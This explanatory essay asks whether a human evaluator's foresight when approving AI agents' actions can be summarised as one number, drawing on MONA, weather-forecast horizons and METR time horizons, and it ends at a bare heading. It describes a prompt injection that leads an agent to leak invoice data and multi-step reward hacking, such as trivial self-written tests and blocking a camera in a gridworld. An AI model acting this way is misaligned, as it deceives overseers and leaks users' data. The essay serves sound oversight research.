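# Can an evaluator's foresight horizon be summarized as a single number?

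## What a foresight horizon is and how it is measured

A foresight horizon is how far ahead someone can reliably judge the consequences of an action. The idea matters for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching an inbox, editing a file or sending a message. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking an action with outside effects, and that person has to judge what the action will lead to.

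*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who looks only at that request may well approve it, and will learn what the file contained only after it has left the company, if at all.

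The person in this story is the evaluator. The word also covers a group, or another AI model, that does the same job.

### Stepwise approval

Stepwise approval is feedback on each action based on how good it seems for the future, without reference to the final result. It can be used to allow or block actions while the agent works, as with the invoices, or to train the agent. Most of the theory concerns training, but both uses depend on the same human ability to guess where an action will lead.

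The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that the agent acts only on what looks good both to it and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well it can choose.

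In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method. The method targets a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. The agent can then learn to take an early action purely because it makes later rewards easier to get. In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which the researchers score against those tests. Ordinary training produces correct tests that are trivially easy to pass, followed by bad code that passes them. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning a strategy that earns a high score in a way the designers would not want and needs at least two steps to work.

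MONA removes the payoff from the later steps. In each state *s* the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes two terms:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum includes no reward from later steps, so training encourages long-term planning only through rᴬ. The evaluator must also make this estimate without seeing the action's outcome, because in one experiment the reward hacking came back when approval took outcomes into account.

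The agent's performance therefore depends on how well the evaluator sees ahead, and a proof in the paper makes this precise. If rᴬ equals the true expected value of the state that the action leads to, assuming the best possible choices from then on, the bracket contains the immediate reward plus the best achievable future reward. Picking the action that maximizes this sum is the standard condition for an optimal policy, so an agent that optimizes one step at a time is optimal over the whole task. If rᴬ instead equals the value of carrying on as a competent but imperfect expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert, as measured by the task's reward. Both results assume that someone can state these values correctly, however far off the consequences are. No real evaluator can, although the method tolerated a fair amount of random noise in the approval in a simple gridworld (a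 toy environment of squares on a board).

An evaluator may also foresee a plan's good result but not the bad route to it. In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, Daniel Filan raised an example from the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator approves because they expect the book to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. Filan worried that such evaluators may do worse than people who foresee neither the result nor the route, because they will reward the first move of the scheme. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly if approval came from a prediction market, but he thought the combination was unlikely in a person and that training was unlikely to stumble on it. Either way, a measure of how far an evaluator can see has to specify what the evaluator is foreseeing.

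### How large a step should be

In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could act on. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural step. The method does not prevent cheating within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink steps to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, and to keep them safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. Lindner explained to Filan that ten steps give an agent many more ways to trick an overseer than one step does, and more room to drift into situations that no human understands.

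This is sensible advice, but smaller steps reduce how much an evaluator must take in at once, not how far ahead the evaluator must look. Even when the step is as small as sending report.csv, rᴬ is still a judgement about the rest of the task. To follow the advice, a designer also needs to measure what evaluators can judge accurately.

### From a skill curve to a horizon

The clearest procedure for measuring a foresight horizon comes from ecology. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) define a forecast horizon as the distance at which a forecast's quality falls below a useful level. This definition isn't specific to animals or plants, so the procedure also applies to evaluators of AI agents, though the ecological numbers do not.

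The procedure starts with choosing what to predict. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between forecasting how well the task would go if the evaluator took over after this action and forecasting how useful the action is given that the agent will carry on. They consider the first among the safest but most restrictive forms of approval, and expect the second to be the right choice more often. The second also requires predicting some of the agent's own behaviour, so the same person could have a long horizon for one and a short horizon for the other.

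Hossain and colleagues score evaluators on both the share of harmful actions they let through and the share of legitimate actions they approve. The second measure is needed because an evaluator who refuses everything would get a perfect result on the first. If evaluators state probabilities, the Brier score is another option. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, so lower scores are better.

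A score means little without a baseline, the simple prediction that an evaluator has to beat to show skill. Suppose one action in ten leads to harm. Someone who answers "10%" for every action gets a Brier score of 0.09. An evaluator who gets 0.045 has removed half of that error, which gives a skill of 1 − 0.045/0.09 = 0.5. Skill is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for matching the baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, so approving everything would have been right 50% of the time. People who saw a conventional approval prompt were right 68.3% of the time, comfortably better. But if the same people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates in a setting where only one request in ten was unsafe, they would be right about 87% of the time, and approving everything would be right 90% of the time.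 (This is also a reason to distrust plain accuracy as a score, since letting a harmful action through usually costs more than refusing a harmless one.)

The threshold is the lowest quality of prediction that is still useful for a given decision. For basic research, Petchey and colleagues allow a threshold that is arbitrary or based on how well a simple statistical model performs. For practical forecasts, they want users to set the threshold beforehand. Having users set it fits approvals best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. Applied to foresight horizons, that would mean a higher threshold for a payment than for a draft email.

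With those choices made, a researcher asks evaluators to predict consequences at several distances, plots their skill against distance and reads off where the curve drops below the threshold. The plot is the skill curve and the crossing point is the foresight horizon. Here are two invented curves, with distance in agent steps:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
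| Skill of evaluator A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Skill of evaluator B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A's horizon is 5 steps at a threshold of 0.5, 2 steps at 0.7, and 20 steps at 0.2. The choice of threshold therefore changes the horizon by a factor of ten, even though A's abilities stay the same.

At a threshold of 0.5, B has a horizon of 5 steps, the same as A. At 0.7, B has a longer horizon than A (between 3 and 4 steps, by linear interpolation), and at 0.2 B's horizon is less than half as long as A's. Which evaluator is more far-sighted therefore depends on the decision at hand. Petchey and colleagues warn about this situation, in which one forecast starts out excellent and collapses while another starts out mediocre and fades slowly. A horizon is not really a measurement unless its threshold is stated, and even then it is only one point on a curve.

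The same paper notes that forecast quality varies from case to case, so the crossing point is properly a range. Skill also does not always fall with distance. Petchey and colleagues cite a study of extinction risk in which predictions were good for the near and the far future but poor in between, which they call a blind spot. In such cases, the skill curve can cross the threshold more than once. An evaluator might likewise be sure that a project will finish on time but have no idea what state it will be in halfway through.

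### What the system allows and what the evaluator achieves

An evaluator's foresight horizon can be short because even the best possible model could not predict the system far ahead, or because the evaluator predicts less well than that model would. Petchey and colleagues make the same distinction for models, using "intrinsic predictability" for what the best possible model of a system could achieve and "realised predictability" for what a particular model does achieve.

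*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has a good example of a wide gap between intrinsic and realised predictability. An agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", a command so common that it looks like routine installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Anyone who opens the file can see much of what will happen, so intrinsic predictability may be high. But the approval prompt shows only the command, which leaves the reviewer's realised predictability close to nil. By contrast, when an agent asks to send an opening offer in a negotiation, the reviewer can read every word and still not know how the other side will respond, and perhaps nobody could predict it.

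The remedy depends on which kind of limit applies. Better information, training or tools can raise realised predictability up to the intrinsic limit, and no further. Weather forecasters have pushed their horizon outward over the decades with more computing power and better methods. Chaotic systems are less generous. There, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby starting points move apart. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the horizon is about

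T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial error adds only a fixed amount, ln 2/λ, to the horizon. Even much better information therefore extends the horizon only slightly, and moving the threshold matters less than it did for evaluator A. It is an open question whether the tasks people give to AI agents behave this way. Tasks that depend on markets or crowds probably do, but plenty of office work probably doesn't.

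### Units

A horizon needs a unit, such as time or distance. Petchey and colleagues give the example of a horizon of just over 600 kilometres, the distance within which one bird community predicts the make-up of another well enough. Three units are plausible for the approval of agents' actions.

Clock time is the most familiar measure, and it matters for whether anyone can step in before the harm arrives. But it fits agents poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that users can face hundreds of approval prompts in a session, so an hour ahead may be hundreds of actions ahead. A single action can also take effect long after the agent has finished, such as an instruction to delete an archive next month. A horizon in clock time is also easily confused with the AI time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. That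 figure measures the agent and has no fixed relation to how far ahead an evaluator can see.

Agent steps match how MONA works and are easy to count in a log, but their consequences vary enormously.

A horizon measured in causal links counts the separate cause-and-effect connections between an action and its consequence. This measure is probably the closest to what makes prediction hard. Causal links are also the hardest to count, though the monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built records something similar by tracking which file derives from which, who copied what where, and who gained access. The invoice case has two links, from the raw rows to report.csv and from report.csv to the auditor. The disclosure is zero steps ahead, because sending the file is itself the breach. A horizon in steps or minutes would therefore miss the evaluator's difficulty, which lies in the history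 behind the action.

### Three views, and a missing measurement

People could take three positions on whether one number is enough. The first is that an evaluator's skill falls with distance regularly enough for a single horizon, with its threshold stated, to be a workable summary. The second is that horizons differ so much between domains, types of action and evaluators that only a horizon profile, with a separate figure for each combination, is meaningful. The third is that distance is the wrong thing to measure, because what the evaluator knows about an action matters more than how far off its consequences are.

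A direct measurement would do much to settle this, but nobody appears to have made one for people judging AI agents. In the closest study, by Hossain and colleagues, 80 unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or refuse single actions by an agent. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions under a conventional prompt and 24.2% under the best interface, which described the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. These are the right kind of judgements, on realistic requests. However, the study varied the information on the screen, its arrangement and the length of the workflow (up to 12 steps), but not how far ahead the consequences lay, so its results cannot be plotted as a skill curve.

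Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, come closer to measuring how skill changes with distance. They showed 25 people the first 20 moves of another person in a gridworld and asked them to predict the next five, and ran a similar study with scripted agents. People predicted purposeful behaviour, such as carrying all the pink blocks to a corner, better than the researchers' algorithm did, but they did worse on some repetitive patterns. Accuracy at each of the five moves would make a short skill curve. However, that curve would measure how well people predict actions, and an evaluator can predict the next five actions correctly without seeing that the fifth is a disaster.

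*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) provides one discouraging result about predicting distant consequences. Researchers in language processing looked at 45 pairs of research ideas from their own specialities and predicted which idea in each pair would work better. Majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60.0%, but that figure overstates their accuracy because the same test was used to select them. The result has no shorter-distance comparison, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with distance. Choosing between two promising ideas is also harder than spotting a harmful action.

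The experiments on stepwise approval don't fill the gap either, because no people did the approving. Farquhar and colleagues used language models and hand-written rules as evaluators, and in the gridworld they used a value function computed from the behaviour they wanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that exact function with noisy and learned versions. The best learned evaluator led to no reward hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the shortfall to very short training runs, so we can learn little from the result about how good an evaluator's foresight has to be, and nothing about how good a person's is.

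## The view that one number is enough

No one has measured this directly, so the case for a single horizon has to rest on theory and on evidence from neighbouring fields. An evaluator can be better at some things than others, as long as its horizon at a stated threshold varies so little across the actions it will meet that a designer who relies on it will seldom make a serious mistake. Each of the four main arguments for this has some merit, but each weakens when the evaluator moves to a different kind of system.

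### Steady error growth

The horizon formula for chaotic systems gives the view its firmest support. With λ as the rate at which errors grow, δ₀ as the initial error and Δ as the largest error that the decision can tolerate, it reads:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors grow at λ = 0.5 per day and the decision can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the horizon is 4.6/0.5, or 9.2 days. Here is what happens when one thing changes at a time:

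| Change | Horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 days |
| Half the initial error | 10.6 days |
| One tenth of the initial error | 13.8 days |
| Half the tolerated error | 7.8 days |
| Twice the growth rate λ | 4.6 days |
| One tenth of the growth rate λ | 92 days |

Halving the initial error lengthens the horizon by just 1.4 days, and halving the tolerated error shortens it by the same amount. Doubling the horizon would require an initial error a hundred times smaller. Within this one system, careful and careless evaluators therefore have fairly similar horizons, and moderate changes to the tolerated error don't matter much, so "about nine days" is a fair summary.

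But λ is a property of the system, and agents work in more than one system. In a single afternoon, an agent might rename some files, where a small misjudgement stays small, and post an announcement on social media, where it may grow. If λ were 0.05 per day for the files and 5 per day for the announcement (both figures are invented), the same evaluator with the same ratio of 100 would have a horizon of 92 days for the files and 22 hours for the announcement. The average, about 46 days, is half the right figure for the files and 50 times the right figure for the announcement.

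The stability also depends on the evaluator starting with an accurate picture. If the initial error is a quarter of what the decision can tolerate, the horizon is 2.8 days, and halving the error lengthens it by half. If the initial error equals the tolerable error, the logarithm is zero and so is the horizon. Someone who approves sending report.csv without knowing what is in the file starts in roughly that position, so better information could greatly lengthen their horizon.

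Much office work may not follow this formula, because its consequences arrive through a chain of separate events. Suppose an evaluator judges each causal link correctly with probability p, independently. The chance of getting n links right is pⁿ, and the horizon, where this chance falls to a threshold q, is ln q / ln p links. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, says a similar multiplication of steps may explain why longer tasks are harder for AI systems. With a threshold of 0.5, the horizon is between 6 and 7 links if p = 0.9, and between 13 and 14 if p = 0.95. Halving the error rate per link roughly doubles the horizon, whereas halving the initial error in the chaotic example added only 15%.

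In this chain model, a single number, p, fixes the whole skill curve, so knowing the horizon at one threshold would give the horizon at every other. However, this works only if every link is about equally hard to judge, and the number would differ a great deal between evaluators.

### Good forecasters tend to stay good

A single horizon would also make sense if foresight were a general ability that carried over between topics. The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and in the next, on different questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's scores predicted the next year's perfectly, and 0 would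 mean that they were no help in predicting them. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.65 implies that the better of two forecasters this year has about a 72% chance of being better next year.

Tetlock and Gardner also found that about 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2% in a given year, kept that rank the following year. The organizers had put them into teams together, which probably helped. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead, which is almost the same as having a horizon at least three times as long.

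These results apply only loosely to approving agents' actions. Tournament forecasters could spend days on a question and revise their answers as news came in, while someone facing an approval prompt may spend only a few seconds on it. The tournament questions concerned politics, economics and international affairs. The correlation of 0.65 compares one mixed set of such questions with another, so it doesn't show whether a person who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting oil prices, let alone at judging file permissions.

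Even a much higher correlation would support only a ranking of evaluators, which is less than a shared horizon. The difference is easiest to see in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardized exams. A simple version gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and puts the chance of a right answer at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Suppose one evaluator has an ability of 4 and another has an ability of 2. In file management, difficulty rises by 0.2 with each step ahead, so at a threshold of 50% their horizons are 20 and 10 steps. In negotiations, difficulty rises by 1 with each step, so their horizons are 4 and 2 steps. The first evaluator's horizon is twice as long in both domains, but each evaluator's horizon differs between domains. Deriving a single horizon from a ranking also requires assuming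 that difficulty rises with distance in the same way in every domain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single score for general capability, but it works better for ranking models than for predicting the length of their horizons. This matters here because the evaluator may itself be an AI model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the index goes with a doubling of the AI time horizon at 80% success. But when Naam compared horizons projected from such scores with the companies' records of their own research work, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time taken by skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold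 correction would still leave the projections three or four times too long, even though the tasks all belong to AI research and programming.

General capability may also fail to carry over to judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and included tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Scoring an argument is closer to an evaluator's job than writing code is, though it isn't the same as foreseeing consequences. A model's score on a scale built from coding and mathematics would be a poor guide to how far ahead it can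 judge.

### Designers have to choose one setting

However complicated evaluators are, someone who trains an agent has to choose particular values for the program. With MONA, the most important is the optimization horizon, the number of steps of future reward that count when the agent learns which action to take. Unlike a foresight horizon, which is a property of the evaluator, it is a setting in the agent's training. Pure MONA uses an optimization horizon of one step, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues also describe versions in between, where the agent learns from the rewards of the next M steps plus the evaluator's approval of what comes after.

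They tested how this setting interacts with the quality of approval in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. On a 4 × 4 board, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

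The researchers based the exact approval on the value of each position to an agent that behaves as the designers intend, and they imitated poor foresight by adding random noise to that approval. In the noisiest condition they describe in detail, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

With exact approval, an optimization horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and much longer ones led the agent to block the camera. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so the workable range shifted upward. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a setting at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for anyone who favours a single number, because the designers needed only one setting and could adjust it to suit the evaluator.

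The evaluator only partly determines which optimization horizons work. In another version of the game, the agent had to use one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the optimization horizon could be before the agent began to cheat. So the lower end of the workable range depended on how noisy the approval was, while the upper end also depended on how many steps cheating took. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers will not know this in practice and will have to make a conservative guess. They would have to guess even if they had measured the evaluator perfectly.

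Without any approval, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided reward hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. A bad enough evaluator can therefore be worse than none, and a horizon of zero would not distinguish an evaluator who adds nothing from one who does harm.

The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about foresight, because the noise was equally strong everywhere. It therefore represents an evaluator whose judgement is generally unreliable, rather than one who judges near consequences well and distant ones badly. A closer test would use an approval function that counted consequences only up to, say, five steps away. Farquhar and colleagues tested only the extreme case, in which the evaluator sees nothing ahead.

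Heath has since built a wider range of evaluators for the same game. Besides exact and noisy approval, they include a misspecified version, which is systematically wrong, and learned versions with and without calibration (an adjustment that makes stated probabilities match observed frequencies). A learned evaluator consists of two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, the other estimates the probability that it belongs to cheating, and the agent's reward is the difference. These additions are much more like real evaluators than an exact function with added noise, because people's errors are rarely random. A person who doesn't think of a kind of consequence will probably miss it every time.

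The experiments were too small to show how the workable range responds. Heath tried optimization horizons of only one and four steps, mostly with a single run of each configuration, and trained agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, where the original experiments used about a million. The short training may explain why the best learned evaluator led to no cheating, since an agent that fails at everything has little chance to cheat. Heath's main comparison leaves out the noisy and misspecified evaluators, so it is still unknown whether systematic errors shift the range the same way random ones do.

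Having to choose one setting doesn't show that there is one thing to measure. A designer can start from a horizon profile and reduce it to a single value, for instance by taking the minimum to be cautious. Even that may be unnecessary for approvals while an agent is working, because a program can easily apply one limit to payments and another to draft emails.

### The precedent of METR's time horizon

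Rough single numbers have proved useful elsewhere, and METR's AI time horizon is the best-known example in AI. METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. One of the measure's main developers still defends the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, in a note for METR on the measure's limitations. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly change the slope. The developer concedes that the figure for any one model is imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note also concedes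 that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen and clicking, than for software tasks.

Newer work mostly confirms that the trend in horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

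That would be little help to someone setting a limit on an agent, because a trend is useful for forecasting AI progress but a limit depends on the level. If a foresight horizon of 10 steps were uncertain by the same factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 steps to 23. There is also no reason to expect human foresight to double every few months, so showing a trend, which METR's number does best, would be of little use for human evaluators.

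METR's data also provide a test of whether one threshold can stand in for the others. If every agent's success fell with task length at the average rate that METR found on its original tasks, the 80% horizon would always be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
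| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 can do tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 can by the 50% measure, but the two are almost level by the 80% measure. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this could be partly chance, and according to the note on limitations, the curve has too few parameters to fit its upper and lower parts separately. Still, anyone deciding how much to delegate would care more about the 80% figure, or a stricter one. Approving dangerous actions may well require something like 99% reliability, but METR considers a 99% horizon impossible to measure without much larger and better sets of tasks, with around 300 highly varied ones at each length.

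An average can also hide differences between tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length did little to predict which group a task would fall into. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar spread between kinds of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If human evaluators vary in the same way, someone with a horizon of five steps might judge some kinds of action well at ten steps and others badly at one.

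The same proportional increase in distance may also add more difficulty at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator's skill curve could also have flat stretches, and near one of them a tiny change in the threshold would change the horizon a lot.

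Before METR relies on a time horizon in a new domain, it checks that longer tasks are harder for the models. For questions about videos, the link between length and difficulty was too weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps. In such cases, it suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative than a horizon. Researchers could usefully run the same check on people who approve agents' actions. If those people did almost as badly one step before the harm as ten steps before it, it would be worth reporting only their score, without a horizon.

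## The view that each domain needs its own horizon

People who favour a horizon profile hold that a horizon means something only for a named domain, quantity and evaluator, because changing any of them can change the figure. On this view, saying only that an evaluator can see ten steps ahead leaves out most of what a designer needs to know. An accountant, for example, might see far ahead when judging payments but hardly at all when judging changes to a website.

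Weather forecasting has the best data for testing this, since forecasters make the same kinds of predictions every day and soon find out how accurate those predictions were.

### One forecaster, many horizons

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured how far ahead the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts could predict the weather. The centre runs its computer model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, so each forecast is a spread of possible outcomes. Buizza and Leutbecher took 107 of these forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each reaching 32 days ahead, and subtracted the model's habitual past errors.

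They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. For the temperature at one place, let F(x) be the forecast probability that it will be x or lower. Let H(x) be 0 for temperatures below the one that occurred and 1 from there upward. The score is

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

The score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities, and a perfect forecast gets zero. The baseline was climatology, meaning the range of weather at the same time of year over the previous two decades. The horizon was the point at which the forecasts stopped beating that baseline at the 99% significance level.

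Buizza and Leutbecher put the horizon at 16 to 23 days for values at a single point and moment. Their detailed results, in days, spread a little wider:

| Predicted quantity | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| East–west wind, about 1.5 km up | 17 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Temperature, about 12 km up | 28 | 19 | 19.5 |
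| East–west wind, about 12 km up | 23.5 | 21 | 25.5 |

Averages over time are easier to predict than values at a single moment. For lower-level temperature in the southern hemisphere, the horizon rose from 16.5 days to 25 when the forecast was for an eight-day average. Across all the results, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Part of the gain comes from including earlier days, which are easier to predict, but Buizza and Leutbecher found that this didn't explain all of it.

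They also cite work by Vitart and colleagues on large weather patterns. In 2013 the same centre could predict about 27 days ahead for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels east around the tropics, but only about 13 days ahead for the North Atlantic oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects European weather.

So one forecaster has horizons that differ by a factor of two within one physical system. The difference is real but not huge, and a supporter of the single number could fairly reply that "about three weeks" covers most of the table. Whether that summary is good enough depends largely on how much error is acceptable in a given decision.

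The evaluator's habitual errors also shorten its horizon, by different amounts in different places. In the tropics, correcting for them lengthened the horizon for lower-level temperature from 12.5 days to 22, and for eight-day averages of it from 6.5 days to more than 28. In the southern hemisphere, the correction made no difference to the horizon for the same temperature at a single moment. If human evaluators are similar, telling them about their usual mistakes could add a great deal of foresight in one domain and none in another.

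When the threshold is statistical significance, the horizon depends on how much data the researchers have. For air pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, the horizon was about three weeks with all 107 forecasts and 18.5 days with a subset of 28 spread over the year. Buizza and Leutbecher acknowledge that a forecast can be significantly better than climatology and still be too weak for most users. Anyone approving an agent's actions would need a stricter threshold, which would give a shorter horizon.

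### A limit that better data may not move

In the error-growth formula for chaotic systems, the horizon always lengthens as the initial error shrinks, but only slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the horizon of some systems never exceeds a fixed limit, however small the initial error.

His argument depends on errors growing faster at smaller scales. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an error the size of a storm system takes 8 days to ruin the forecast for a continent. An error half that size takes 4 days to grow to the size of a storm system, an error a quarter that size takes 2 days to double, and so on. A forecaster who eliminates ever smaller errors can therefore forecast 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... days ahead. This sum never passes 16, so eliminating the smallest errors adds almost nothing.

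Whether a system behaves like this depends on how its kinetic energy is distributed across scales. If K is the number of waves that fit around the globe, the limit is finite when energy falls off more slowly than K⁻³ as K increases. Buizza and Leutbecher explain that the atmosphere's energy falls off roughly as K⁻³ at large scales but much more slowly, as K^(−5/3), at smaller ones. Lorenz estimated a limit of 16.8 days for one version of his model.

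Buizza and Leutbecher don't dispute this mechanism, even though many of their horizons are longer. They point out that a forecast that can no longer predict the weather in detail can still get the odds right, because slow-moving parts of the system, such as the ocean, still influence what is likely. An evaluator might likewise have no idea what an agent's negotiation will look like next week but be fairly sure it will end in a deal.

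An experiment with an AI weather model suggests that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of a model called GraphCast until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020. The resulting forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33. The method requires the outcome in advance, so it can't be used to make real forecasts. Some of the adjustment also made up for GraphCast's own faults. The same starting conditions reduced error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather.

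AI models may also be unreliable for finding the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that tiny errors grow more slowly in these models than in physics-based ones. It compares four versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew more realistically, but the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that a model trained on widely spaced snapshots learns the average effect of fast, small motions without picking up the errors those motions cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent AI models, whose errors spread to larger scales but grow too slowly at the start. Lorenz's limit has therefore not been disproved, though its exact position is in doubt.

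The Pangu-Weather result also shows how much the unit matters. The version with 24-hour steps is skilful for about 9 steps, or 9 days, while the version with 1-hour steps is skilful for 48 steps, or only 2 days. The second version therefore has the longer horizon in steps but the much shorter one in days. A person who reviews every click an agent makes may have a worse idea of where the project is heading than someone who reads a daily summary. If so, that would be a drawback of the small steps that MONA recommends, but nobody seems to have tested this.

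Progress can also be specific to one quantity. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer and Tietsche, 2026) describes a new AI model that predicts the cloud component of the Madden–Julian oscillation eight days further ahead than the European centre's physics-based model does. On the full index of the oscillation, which also includes winds, the new model matches or exceeds the older one. Measuring only the clouds would therefore have overstated the improvement.

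### Nuclear weapons and borders

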